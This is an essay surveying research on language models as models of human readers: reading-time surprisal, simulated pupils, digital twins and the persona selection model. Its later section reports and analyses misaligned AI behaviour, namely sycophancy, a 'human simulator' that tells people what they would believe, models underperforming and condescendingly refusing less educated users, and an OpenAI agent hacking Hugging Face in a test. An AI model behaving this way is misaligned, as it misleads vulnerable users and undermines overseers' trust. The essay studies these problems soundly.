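How a text comes across also depends on how easy it is to read. Researchers measure this by tracking people's eyes, or by having them press a key to reveal each word. People read predictable words faster, so surprisal should help to explain how long they spend on a word:

reading time = a + b · surprisal + effects of other properties of the word

If b were 4 milliseconds per bit, a word with a surprisal of 10 bits would take 36 milliseconds longer than a word with a surprisal of 1 bit. Researchers test a language model by checking how much adding its surprisals improves the equation's fit compared with using the other properties alone.

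For years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From around 2022, studies of more powerful models found that better prediction went with a worse account of reading times, as Oh and Linzen (2026) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. The newer models predict words better than people do. In one analysis they cite, models trained on about two billion tokens fit reading times best, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12.

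Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between models' predictions and people's to two kinds of memory. The first is the model's long-term memory of its training text. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers don't know where he was born. Such proper names are much more predictable to models than to people, and the mismatch is worse for larger models.

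Models also differ from human readers in short-term memory. A model can look back at every earlier word in its context, whereas people forget. If a passage repeats, a model predicts the second copy almost perfectly, which people can't do. People also stumble badly over "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, but models' surprisals predict only mild difficulty. This is possibly because the models can keep several readings of the sentence open at once.

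The evidence for these explanations is mostly correlational, and Oh and Linzen call for experiments that vary readers' knowledge and memory directly. But several studies have found that a model's surprisals fit reading times better when researchers limit its access to earlier words.

Škrjanec and Demberg, whom Oh and Linzen cite, found that training a model on some text from biology and physics textbooks made it better at predicting the reading times of people who knew the subject, but training it on too much made it worse. A good model of how the physicist, rather than the child, reads about the sky therefore needs training on some physics text, but not so much that it predicts the text much better than the physicist would.

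### Why good prediction is not a good model of the reader

Training rewards a model only for predicting what the writer will write next, which can differ greatly from what a particular reader expects. Suppose a textbook contains the sentence "The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering." After "Rayleigh", a good model might give "scattering" a probability of 0.99, a surprisal of about 0.01 bits. A six-year-old who has never heard the phrase might give it a probability of 0.001, a surprisal of about 10 bits. The gap widens as the model gets better at predicting textbooks. An assistant that used its own surprisal to find difficult words would miss the phrase the child can't follow.

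The argument from prediction therefore applies mainly to the readers that writers imagine. The measure in *Language Models Model Us* has a similar limit. A model that assigns high probability to a user's messages is good at predicting what that user will write, but it may still be bad at predicting what would surprise the user as a reader.

Predicting text better than people do doesn't rule out a good model of the reader, either. A model's surprisal reflects its own prediction of the next word, but the model may separately represent what someone else would expect. GPT-3 seemed to do this when it wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first. A model could be almost certain that "scattering" will follow "Rayleigh" and still predict that a child will ask what "Rayleigh" means. Models get some practice at this from forum threads, where confused readers often reply that they are lost.

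To test whether a language model can represent different readers, researchers could give children and physicists the same unfinished sentences and record the words they guess. They would then describe each group to the model and ask what its members would guess, rather than asking the model to complete the sentences itself. If the model's answers matched each group's guesses, including the wrong ones, it would have a usable representation of those readers, whether it predicts the actual text well or badly.

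## How well models imitate particular kinds of people

A model may recognize that a six-year-old is asking about the sky and still be unable to talk the way a six-year-old would. Recognizing a child takes only a few clues that are more common in children's language than in adults', but imitating one also requires leaving out what children don't know, making the mistakes they make, and varying as much as they do. Thirty children will explain the blue sky in many different ways, so a model that gives the most common explanation thirty times imitates the class poorly, even if that explanation is the best single guess for each child.

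### Fitting a group and fitting a person

A simulation can match a group perfectly without predicting anyone in it. Suppose that 69% of pupils get a reading question right, and compare three ways of simulating them:

| Simulation | Simulated pupils who are right | Answers that match the real pupil's |
|---|---|---|
| Every pupil answers correctly | 100% | 69% |
| A random 69% answer correctly | 69% | 57% |
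| The same 69% as in reality answer correctly | 69% | 100% |

The first simulation, in which nobody makes a mistake, matches more of the individual answers than the second, which matches the group's overall results exactly but contains no information about which pupils struggle. Researchers who score simulations only by individual accuracy will therefore tend to favor models that make everyone alike.

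Likelihood avoids this problem because it depends on the probability the model assigned to each person's actual response. In this example, a model that gives every pupil a 69% chance of being right has an average surprisal of 0.89 bits. One that gives every pupil a 97% chance averages 1.60 bits, because it assigns only a 3% chance to a pupil getting the question wrong, and many do.

### Psych-201

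In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to their dataset Psych-201, which contains written transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for real words and another for the rest. Other experiments involve gambling, memory, moral dilemmas or economic games.

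The researchers ran each transcript through a model and averaged the model's surprisal over the person's responses alone. A lower average means a better fit. They compared Qwen, Llama and Olmo base models with the post-trained models made from them, and expressed each difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect.

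Post-training made the fit worse in almost every comparison. The average loss was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Newer base models fit people better than older ones, but the loss from instruction training also grew with each generation of Qwen:

| Generation | Average loss of fit (d) |
|---|---|
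| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The best fit of all came from an older base model, Qwen2.5-72B, but the latest Qwen generations have no base models that large.

Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top choices match people's responses less often than the base models' do. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, because it would leave the top choice unchanged, so post-training must also change which response the model ranks as most likely. The drop was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The researchers suggest that base models learn people's rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

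These effects are small, and a post-trained model still predicts people's responses fairly well. The effects are convincing because they are consistent across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training.

Further training can also improve the fit. Researchers had fine-tuned Centaur on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of the dataset. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur fit people better by an average of 0.28, which is larger than any of the average losses above. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the format of the transcripts, but the result is good evidence that the damage depends on what the training rewards rather than on training as such.

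### Facts about the participant

Persona induction means giving a model facts about a person and asking it to respond as that person would. Binz and colleagues tested it by putting a short interview before each transcript, in which the participant gave their age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers, where available. The effect on fit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 across models. It was similarly small for base and post-trained models, and no larger in developmental experiments, where age does affect behavior.

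The test gives age little chance to matter, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that models can't use a person's age. When a model predicts someone's fiftieth response, it has already seen the previous 49, which may reveal more than age does. A label also can't reduce an ideal predictor's total loss on a document by more bits than the label contains. For one of eight equally common age groups, that limit is 3 bits, or 0.024 bits for each of the roughly 125 responses per participant in Psych-201. Age could help a lot with the first few responses and barely change the average.

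The result means that personal facts add little once a model has data on how someone behaves. Scoring only each participant's first response would better test whether a model can predict what eight-year-olds do.

### Playing a child

Earlier studies had reported more success. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, choose between two slot machines for ten rounds as if it were a person of a given age. They then fitted its choices to:

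p(choose machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

V is how much better machine 1 has seemed so far, U is how much more uncertain its payoff is, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. A large β₁ means the player sticks with what has paid off, and a large β₂ means the player explores what is still uncertain. As the stated age rose from 2 to 20, the model earned more, explored less and stuck more with the better machine. From 20 to 60, its earnings didn't change with age.

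Research on real children has found similar trends, but no children played these games, and a two-year-old could hardly have followed a written list of past payoffs. The study therefore tests only the direction of the effect.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,296 children aged one to six in two similar tests. Children's results at each age are well known for one of them, in which a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Asked where Maxi will look, three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't take into account that he didn't see the move. Most children answer correctly by four and a half.

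Overall, the simulated children's answers became longer and more often correct with age. But GPT-4 usually gave the right answer about the chocolate even when playing a one-year-old. In one transcript, a model playing an expert who was playing a two-year-old answered "Cupboard!" and added a note that a child this young doesn't yet understand other people's beliefs. The note was right about two-year-olds, but a child without that understanding would have said the drawer.

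Milička and colleagues began some prompts with a real conversation between a child and an adult instead of stating an age. With GPT-3.5, these prompts produced some of the most faithful simulations, so the model could adapt its reasoning to an implicit cue. With GPT-4, they produced answers that were too accurate.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, found that simulated adults can be too accurate. They asked them ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. In the most extreme case, most of a model's simulated people got all ten exactly right. The excess accuracy grew with model size and post-training.

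### Real pupils for comparison

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used 71,789 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told six models to answer as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11 and warned them that the pupil might not always be right. They then compared the distribution of simulated scores with that of half of the real pupils, who averaged 68.7%. The distance in this table is 0 if two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

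| Who answered | Average score | Distance from real pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

By this measure, random guessing resembles a class of children more closely than any of the models does. The request may partly explain this. If most pupils get most questions right, the typical answer to each question is usually correct, even though the typical pupil gets nearly a third of them wrong. A model that always gives the typical answer will therefore score well above the typical pupil.

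Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory by letting them note at most four facts from a text and answer from those notes alone. For Llama 3.3 70B, this cut the gap in average score between simulated and real pupils from 27.9 percentage points to 3.7. But the limit did not make the model forget what a child would forget. The questions that were hard for the simulated pupils were still mostly different from the ones that were hard for real pupils. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.30, compared with 0.90 between the two halves of real pupils. Keeping random facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones.

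More capable models were generally less realistic in this study, but Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, found the opposite with simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil had a written profile of what they knew and which misconceptions they held. The researchers took moments when GPT-5.3 had shown more ability than the profile allowed, and tested whether five model configurations would also exceed the profile at those moments. More capable models generally exceeded it less often.

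The difference in instructions may explain the disagreement. Stronger models are better at following instructions, which helps when they are given a detailed profile, but a model told only to act like a fifth-grader has to know what fifth-graders get wrong. The choice of cases also put GPT-5.3 at a disadvantage, because all of them were its own failures.

Including the earlier conversation made the problem worse. In the subtraction lessons, GPT-5.3 broke the profile again 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models playing novices were also more coherent, wordier and more focused on a solution than real novices, and that giving the models more context strengthened this tendency.

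### Predicting a student instead of playing one

Models that fail in these ways may still have information about what children get wrong. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had the same model, Qwen3.5-397B, simulate students in two ways. The usual way was to play the student. The other was to describe the student in the third person and predict how they would handle the question, including any mistake and the step where it would occur. A program turned the prediction into rules, and the model then wrote an answer that followed them.

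In one example question, a pupil walks 300 meters at 10 meters per minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, because the slower leg takes longer. The model predicted that one third-grader would average the two speeds and get 12.5. The real third-grader got the question wrong, but every role-played version of that child answered 12.

The table shows the share of correct answers on the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with students grouped by their real scores:

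| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Playing a student, with no information about them | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Playing a student, with a profile from their past answers | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Predicting the student first | 15% | 39% | 68% |

In the second kind of role-play, the model made little use of the student's profile, even though it was the same profile used in the prediction method. Writing the profile in the third person was not enough either. When Jiang and colleagues kept that profile but removed the prediction about each question, the average score rose from 38% back to 80%.

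Models role-playing as students sometimes do worse than the real students. On a Chinese third-grade mathematics dataset, they scored about 50%, while the real pupils scored 83%. The models seem to imitate one generic student for each kind of test, who may be much better or much worse than the real ones.

Predicting a particular mistake is still hard. In tutoring chats from Khan Academy, the prediction method reproduced 56.5% of real errors, matching the kind of knowledge, the step and the cause, compared with 11% for the best role-play. But judging from its scores, only about a quarter of the errors it produced matched a real one. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) found that a model solved 92.4% of mathematics questions but simulated students' answers correctly only 66.3% of the time. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a question has one right answer and students can go wrong in several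 ways.

### Flattened groups

A simulation of a group is flattened if its members differ too little, and a caricature if it exaggerates what sets the group apart. A model can produce both errors by giving every member the most common answer in their group. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of another support a new law, simulated support becomes 100% in the first and 0% in the second. All disagreement within the groups disappears, and the difference between them grows from 20 points to 100.

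A richer description of each person ought to prevent this. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their answers with those of their "digital twins". They scored each answer by its distance from the person's:

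accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, accuracy is 0.83. The correlations in this table are between people's answers and their twins' answers to each question, averaged over questions.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
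| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers in addition to demographic facts made no significant difference to how accurately it imitated that person. It did improve the correlation between the answers of these simulated "twins" and those of the real people, so the model learned a little about how individuals differ. The twins varied less than the people, relied on stereotypes and made overly rational choices. The researchers calculate that the twins estimated a group's average answer about as well as a survey of ten real people would.

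Caricature also appears in what simulated people seem to know. Salewski and colleagues found that models described cars better when told to be a man than when told to be a woman. (An image classifier had to identify the cars from the descriptions.)

### Simulations from interviews

The best results for individuals come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers then had the model predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without showing it those answers or close equivalents.

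| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographic facts alone, the model did hardly better than a program that treats everyone the same. With the interview and surveys, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between that program's performance and people's own consistency. The added information also reduced flattening. Compared with simulations from demographics alone, it closed 57% of the gap between simulated and real people in how much they vary, and 60% of the gap in how closely their attitudes follow their ideology.

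Some of this success may require little understanding of people. A conventional program with no language model reached 72.6% using a person's demographics and other survey answers, though it had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Survey answers are strongly related to one another, so a person's views on religion help predict their views on the family.

The better accuracy did not extend to economic games played for real money. The average error in those games was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempts. The simulated players also remained too rational. The results from the games agree with Psych-201, where questionnaire answers and personal facts barely helped to predict behavior in experiments. What people say about themselves apparently helps a model a lot in predicting what else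 they will say, but much less in predicting what they will do. Peng and colleagues used newly written studies on many subjects, which may be why their twins did so much worse.

### The persona selection model

The studies of simulated pupils all used post-trained models, so the models' apparent ignorance of children may be a side effect of being trained as assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. They think post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of what users see. They present this as an older idea, which they trace to Andreas among others.

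Each training example serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like. If training rewards reply y to prompt x, characters who would give that reply become more probable:

p(character | x, y) ∝ p(character) · p(y | x, character)

Suppose that the model gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious character is 30 times likelier than a decent one to slip a security flaw into someone's code. One example of flawed code raises the probability to 23%, and a second raises it to 90%. (The numbers are invented, and real training resembles this calculation only roughly.)

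Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also begin to express a wish to harm people. This may be because they learn to imitate the kind of person who would write such code unasked. The effect goes away when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A decent programmer would also comply with such a request, so the reply is no longer evidence of malice.

Marks and colleagues also cite the finding that steering a model with the activation patterns that represent sarcasm or secrecy in human writing makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Many such patterns survive post-training largely unchanged. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

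Psych-201 offers the account some support. A model that has become more likely to respond as the Assistant should be worse at predicting ordinary people, especially in reasoning experiments, where the Assistant would give the correct answer and people often don't. Post-trained models also fit people even worse when Binz and colleagues put the transcripts into the models' usual chat format. That format is the strongest cue that the Assistant is speaking, but transcripts of people pressing keys are also unusual in it, which might itself worsen the fit.

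Post-training may have altered how the model predicts other people, as well as making the Assistant its default. If the other characters had survived post-training intact, a transcript full of a person's responses should be enough to bring back a suitable one. But post-trained models fit people worse even without the chat format, on transcripts that average more than a hundred responses. Training models to handle images also lowered the fit, although images are not obviously evidence about anyone's character, so some of the loss may just be the ordinary forgetting that happens when a network trains on something new.

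Persona induction failed equally for base and post-trained models, so its failure doesn't help settle the dispute. Centaur is compatible with either view, because training on experiments could either make "a participant" the default character or improve predictions in general.

The persona selection model is about which character speaks by default and how training changes that character. Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts thousands of other people, which is mostly a different matter. A model could get slightly worse at playing each of its characters without losing any of them.

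Researchers could use the existing transcripts to help separate these possibilities by comparing a base model with its post-trained version on, for example, each participant's first, tenth and hundredth responses. If post-training mainly changes the default character, the gap between the two models should shrink as evidence builds up that a particular person is responding, but it should persist to the end of the session if post-training has damaged the model's knowledge of people.

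## What a model of the reader means for alignment

A parent who asks an assistant to explain the blue sky "so my daughter gets it" hasn't defined "gets it". The assistant has to supply a meaning close to the parent's, roughly that the girl should end up with a true idea in words she knows. This ability to fill gaps matters for alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. It supports the hopeful argument that if a system already represents how people understand words, they can give it goals in ordinary language without fully defining what they want. It also raises the worry that a system that predicts what people will believe can aim for their approval instead of the truth.

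### Goals in ordinary language

Much early writing about alignment was about machines that grant wishes too literally. In an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center. A genie could satisfy that wish by throwing her out of the building. To wish safely, the person would have to specify that she survives without burns, along with everything else they care about.

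A system trained only to predict might learn the missing parts by itself. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth pointed out that a simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody would know where to find them. Neural networks are easier to search because they often represent a concept such as "tree" with a single neuron or one direction in their activations. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, meaning a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest, such as the exact positions of the tree's molecules. He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained for prediction would learn a similarly simple representation of human values.

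Developers would still have to train a system to pursue those values, and their feedback is only a proxy for what they want. Wentworth hoped that the feedback would be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people had produced it. He gave this step a 10% to 20% chance if the first one succeeded, or about 10% overall. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appears to do what people want, because people keep the systems that appear to do so. This early version of the hopeful argument therefore depends mostly on avoiding the problem that the worrying argument describes.

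GPT-4 made the debate more concrete. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguished three things that people tend to run together:

- **Understanding values.** A system can predict what people would judge good or bad, though it might lie or stay silent about it.
- **Identifying values.** People have a function they can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones.
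- **Caring about values.** The system acts to bring the good outcomes about.

Although Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, he argued that they had expected identifying those values to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, MIRI's Nate Soares called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom a fairly realistic depiction of AI. When Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, it floods the room. GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and Barnett thought its moral judgments were becoming nearly as reliable as an average person's. Since people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, he concluded that alignment was probably easier than MIRI had thought, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

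Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of values matters because developers have to get those values into the system's preferences, which is harder than getting them into its predictions.

Some of the other commenters treated the dispute as a question of how long an instruction must be to specify complex values. They argued that a developer is unlikely to arrive at such values by chance, but that a program can now include a short line that amounts to "ask GPT what's good". A skeptic answered that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The reply was that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could share all of the system's context. This is a fair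 answer about convenience, but it doesn't explain why the system would act on the advice.

Another commenter thought that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the hard part is ensuring more powerful ones still do under much greater pressure to achieve results. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that training for good behavior generalizes well.

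Barnett seems right about identification, at least for everyday matters. His evidence is less informative about caring, because a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to look helpful would both give sensible answers to moral questions.

### Instructions that rely on judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, relies in practice on the hopeful argument. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision calls for "care" and attention to context, and it can leave the model to work out much of what those words mean. It also drops most of the detailed rules about style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around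 Five Core Values* (2026), the model should instead adapt its style to what people prefer.

In one of the new examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant. The only sign of the user's severe peanut allergy is an email about an old order from another restaurant. The model should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. Under the Spec, it is a mistake to ignore the allergy or to tell the new restaurant about it without asking.

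In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the example and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This limits a document that relies on judgment, because hard cases are where a model is most likely to misunderstand what people mean.

The Spec also limits how far a model should act on its own idea of what people want, and warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, Mowshowitz grants that language models are good at working out what people mean, but doubts that this will be enough as systems become more capable. OpenAI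 acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### The human simulator

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described how training a system to give honest answers could produce one that tells people what they would believe anyway. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show for each plan it considers. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose plans whose videos look good to them.

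Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some way represent the tampering. The researchers would like to ask the AI what really happened, so they add a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the AI's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

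Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the AI's own representation of the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
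| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters always agree on the training cases, as they do in the first two rows, so the honest one can't score higher in training. If the people who label the cases get 20 of 1,000 labels wrong, the human simulator can even score higher, because a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 980.

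Some obvious remedies also fail. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a person watching the video would consider possible. Its answers would then depend more on the internal state without being any more truthful.

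Christiano and colleagues designed this as a worst case. They assume that the AI and the people both reason with tidy networks of probabilities, and acknowledge that real systems are messier. The example shows that this kind of training can produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

Predicting web text already rewards a language model for representing what different people believe. GPT-3, for example, attributed different expectations about the bowling ball to Pat the physicist and Pat the novice. A human simulator, which answers with what people would believe, needs the same ability. Training on people's approval could teach a model to use this ability in its own answers. Many adults believe that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, and a rater who believes this may mark down an answer about scattering. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a questioner asking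 a human simulator whether it is now completely honest. The model answers yes, because the questioner is most likely to believe that.

### Answers that bend to the reader

Real assistants do something similar when they are sycophantic, meaning they give less accurate answers to please users or match their views. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

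Knowing more about the user can make a model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers without context to their answers when given real conversations with the user, synthetic conversations, or a memory profile of the user. Context tended to make models agree with users too readily, though the effect varied between models. Models also mirrored users' political views more, but only when they could accurately infer those views from the context. Users' demographics made no significant difference to either kind of sycophancy.

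The result for political views fits the idea that mirroring depends on an inference about the reader. The result for agreement is harder to explain this way. A model may become more agreeable in a long, friendly conversation simply because people do, and web text contains many such conversations.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for a related problem they called sandbagging, in which a model endorses misconceptions or gives worse answers when the user seems less educated. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that this test used only explicit labels ("very educated" or "very uneducated"), one set of questions and models that weren't publicly available. It also didn't report how the models answered when given no information about the user.

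Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short user biographies in front of multiple-choice questions for GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than with no biography. The effects were weaker on the science questions, where Claude did significantly worse for less educated users but GPT-4's small declines could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

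These results are especially useful because the questions are multiple-choice. An assistant may have good reason to give a child a simpler explanation than a physicist, but the correct option is the same for everyone.

Claude also withheld answers from some users:

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.6% | almost 11% |
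| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

When Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking 44% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. In one refusal, Claude said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered the same question correctly for other users, so it had the knowledge.

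Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, which would teach a model to act as a human simulator for readers like them. The larger effect on misconceptions fits this explanation. But a base model might also give a wrong answer after a biography full of errors, because mistakes tend to occur together on the web. The refusals look more like a crude attempt to avoid misleading people. Most of the biographies were machine-written caricatures, so the effects on real users could be much smaller.

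*Lost in Translation* provides newer and more natural evidence. It varied the fluency of real requests for writing help, producing 190,911 versions, and tested 34 open models. Overall response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests. This is evidence that some users get worse service, but it doesn't establish that the models inferred anything about them, because a poorly organized request is also harder to answer well.

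### Representing what people mean and being guided by it

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the model correctly infers that the user thinks the sky reflects the color of the sea. A model whose objective is approval uses this inference to confirm the belief. A model whose objective is to inform the user also needs the inference, so that it can mention that the sky is blue over deserts too before explaining scattering.

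The tests for presence and use therefore can't distinguish these two models. A probe would find the user's belief in both, and steering that belief would change both models' answers. Researchers could learn more by altering a model's representation of the reader and checking which parts of its answer change. A model guided by what the reader wants to know should change its wording, examples and level of detail while its factual claims stay true, whereas a model guided by approval will change the claims as well. By this standard, the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested did badly, since the biographies changed which facts they endorsed.

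The same distinction applies to instructions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the new Spec followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agent would probably have said no if asked beforehand whether OpenAI would want it to do that. Answering the question correctly is a separate ability from acting on the answer, and Barnett's evidence is mostly about answering.

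Under the persona selection model, the second ability depends on whether post-training has selected a character who wants readers to understand or one who wants to please them. Many training examples fit both characters.

### Weak and strong models of the reader

A simple calculation suggests when flattery becomes worthwhile. Suppose that readers approve of any answer to a yes-or-no question that matches what they already believe, and that a reader's beliefs are right 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) A model that knows the truth and reports it will earn approval 90% of the time. A model that reports its best guess about the reader's belief will earn approval as often as that guess is right:

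flattery earns more approval if r > c

Whether honesty or flattery earns more approval depends on how often the model guesses the reader's belief correctly and how often that belief is true. Honesty earns more if the model guesses correctly 80% of the time, but flattery earns more if it does so 97% of the time. Training on approval could therefore produce an honest model while its guesses are poor, but stop doing so as they improve.

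The threshold is also lower for people who know less. If a reader is right only 60% of the time, training favors flattery even when the model guesses their beliefs with 70% accuracy. So this kind of training would do the most harm to the people least able to notice it, which is the pattern Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. The formula leaves out one advantage of honesty, which is that real readers can change their minds when they read a good explanation.

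A language model with a weak model of its readers also causes problems, because it misreads instructions and can fail to get the truth across even when it has the correct information. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement from 1 to 5 before and after reading a model's response to it. Most forms of pushback did not reliably lead people to recognize that a false statement was false. The responses tended to correct the statement indirectly or mix the correction with affirmation.

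A language model that better understands how readers take hints could write corrections that readers notice. It could also write corrections that protect it from blame while leaving the reader's mistake in place. Better understanding makes both easier, so developers can't rely on it alone to make a system safer.

### Showing users what the model assumes

Transparency might make it easier to tell help from manipulation. A tutor can usually tell a pupil "I assumed you hadn't learned about wavelengths" without spoiling the lesson, and the pupil can correct the assumption. A salesman who quotes the monthly price because a customer seems bad at arithmetic can't say so without undermining the tactic. If users could see what a model assumes about them and how it uses those assumptions, much manipulation would stop working, while most help would work at least as well as before.

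The new Model Spec includes a simple version of this. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example of a user comparing job offers. The model can take into account that the user once said they value predictable hours, as long as it shows the user this assumption and lets them correct it.

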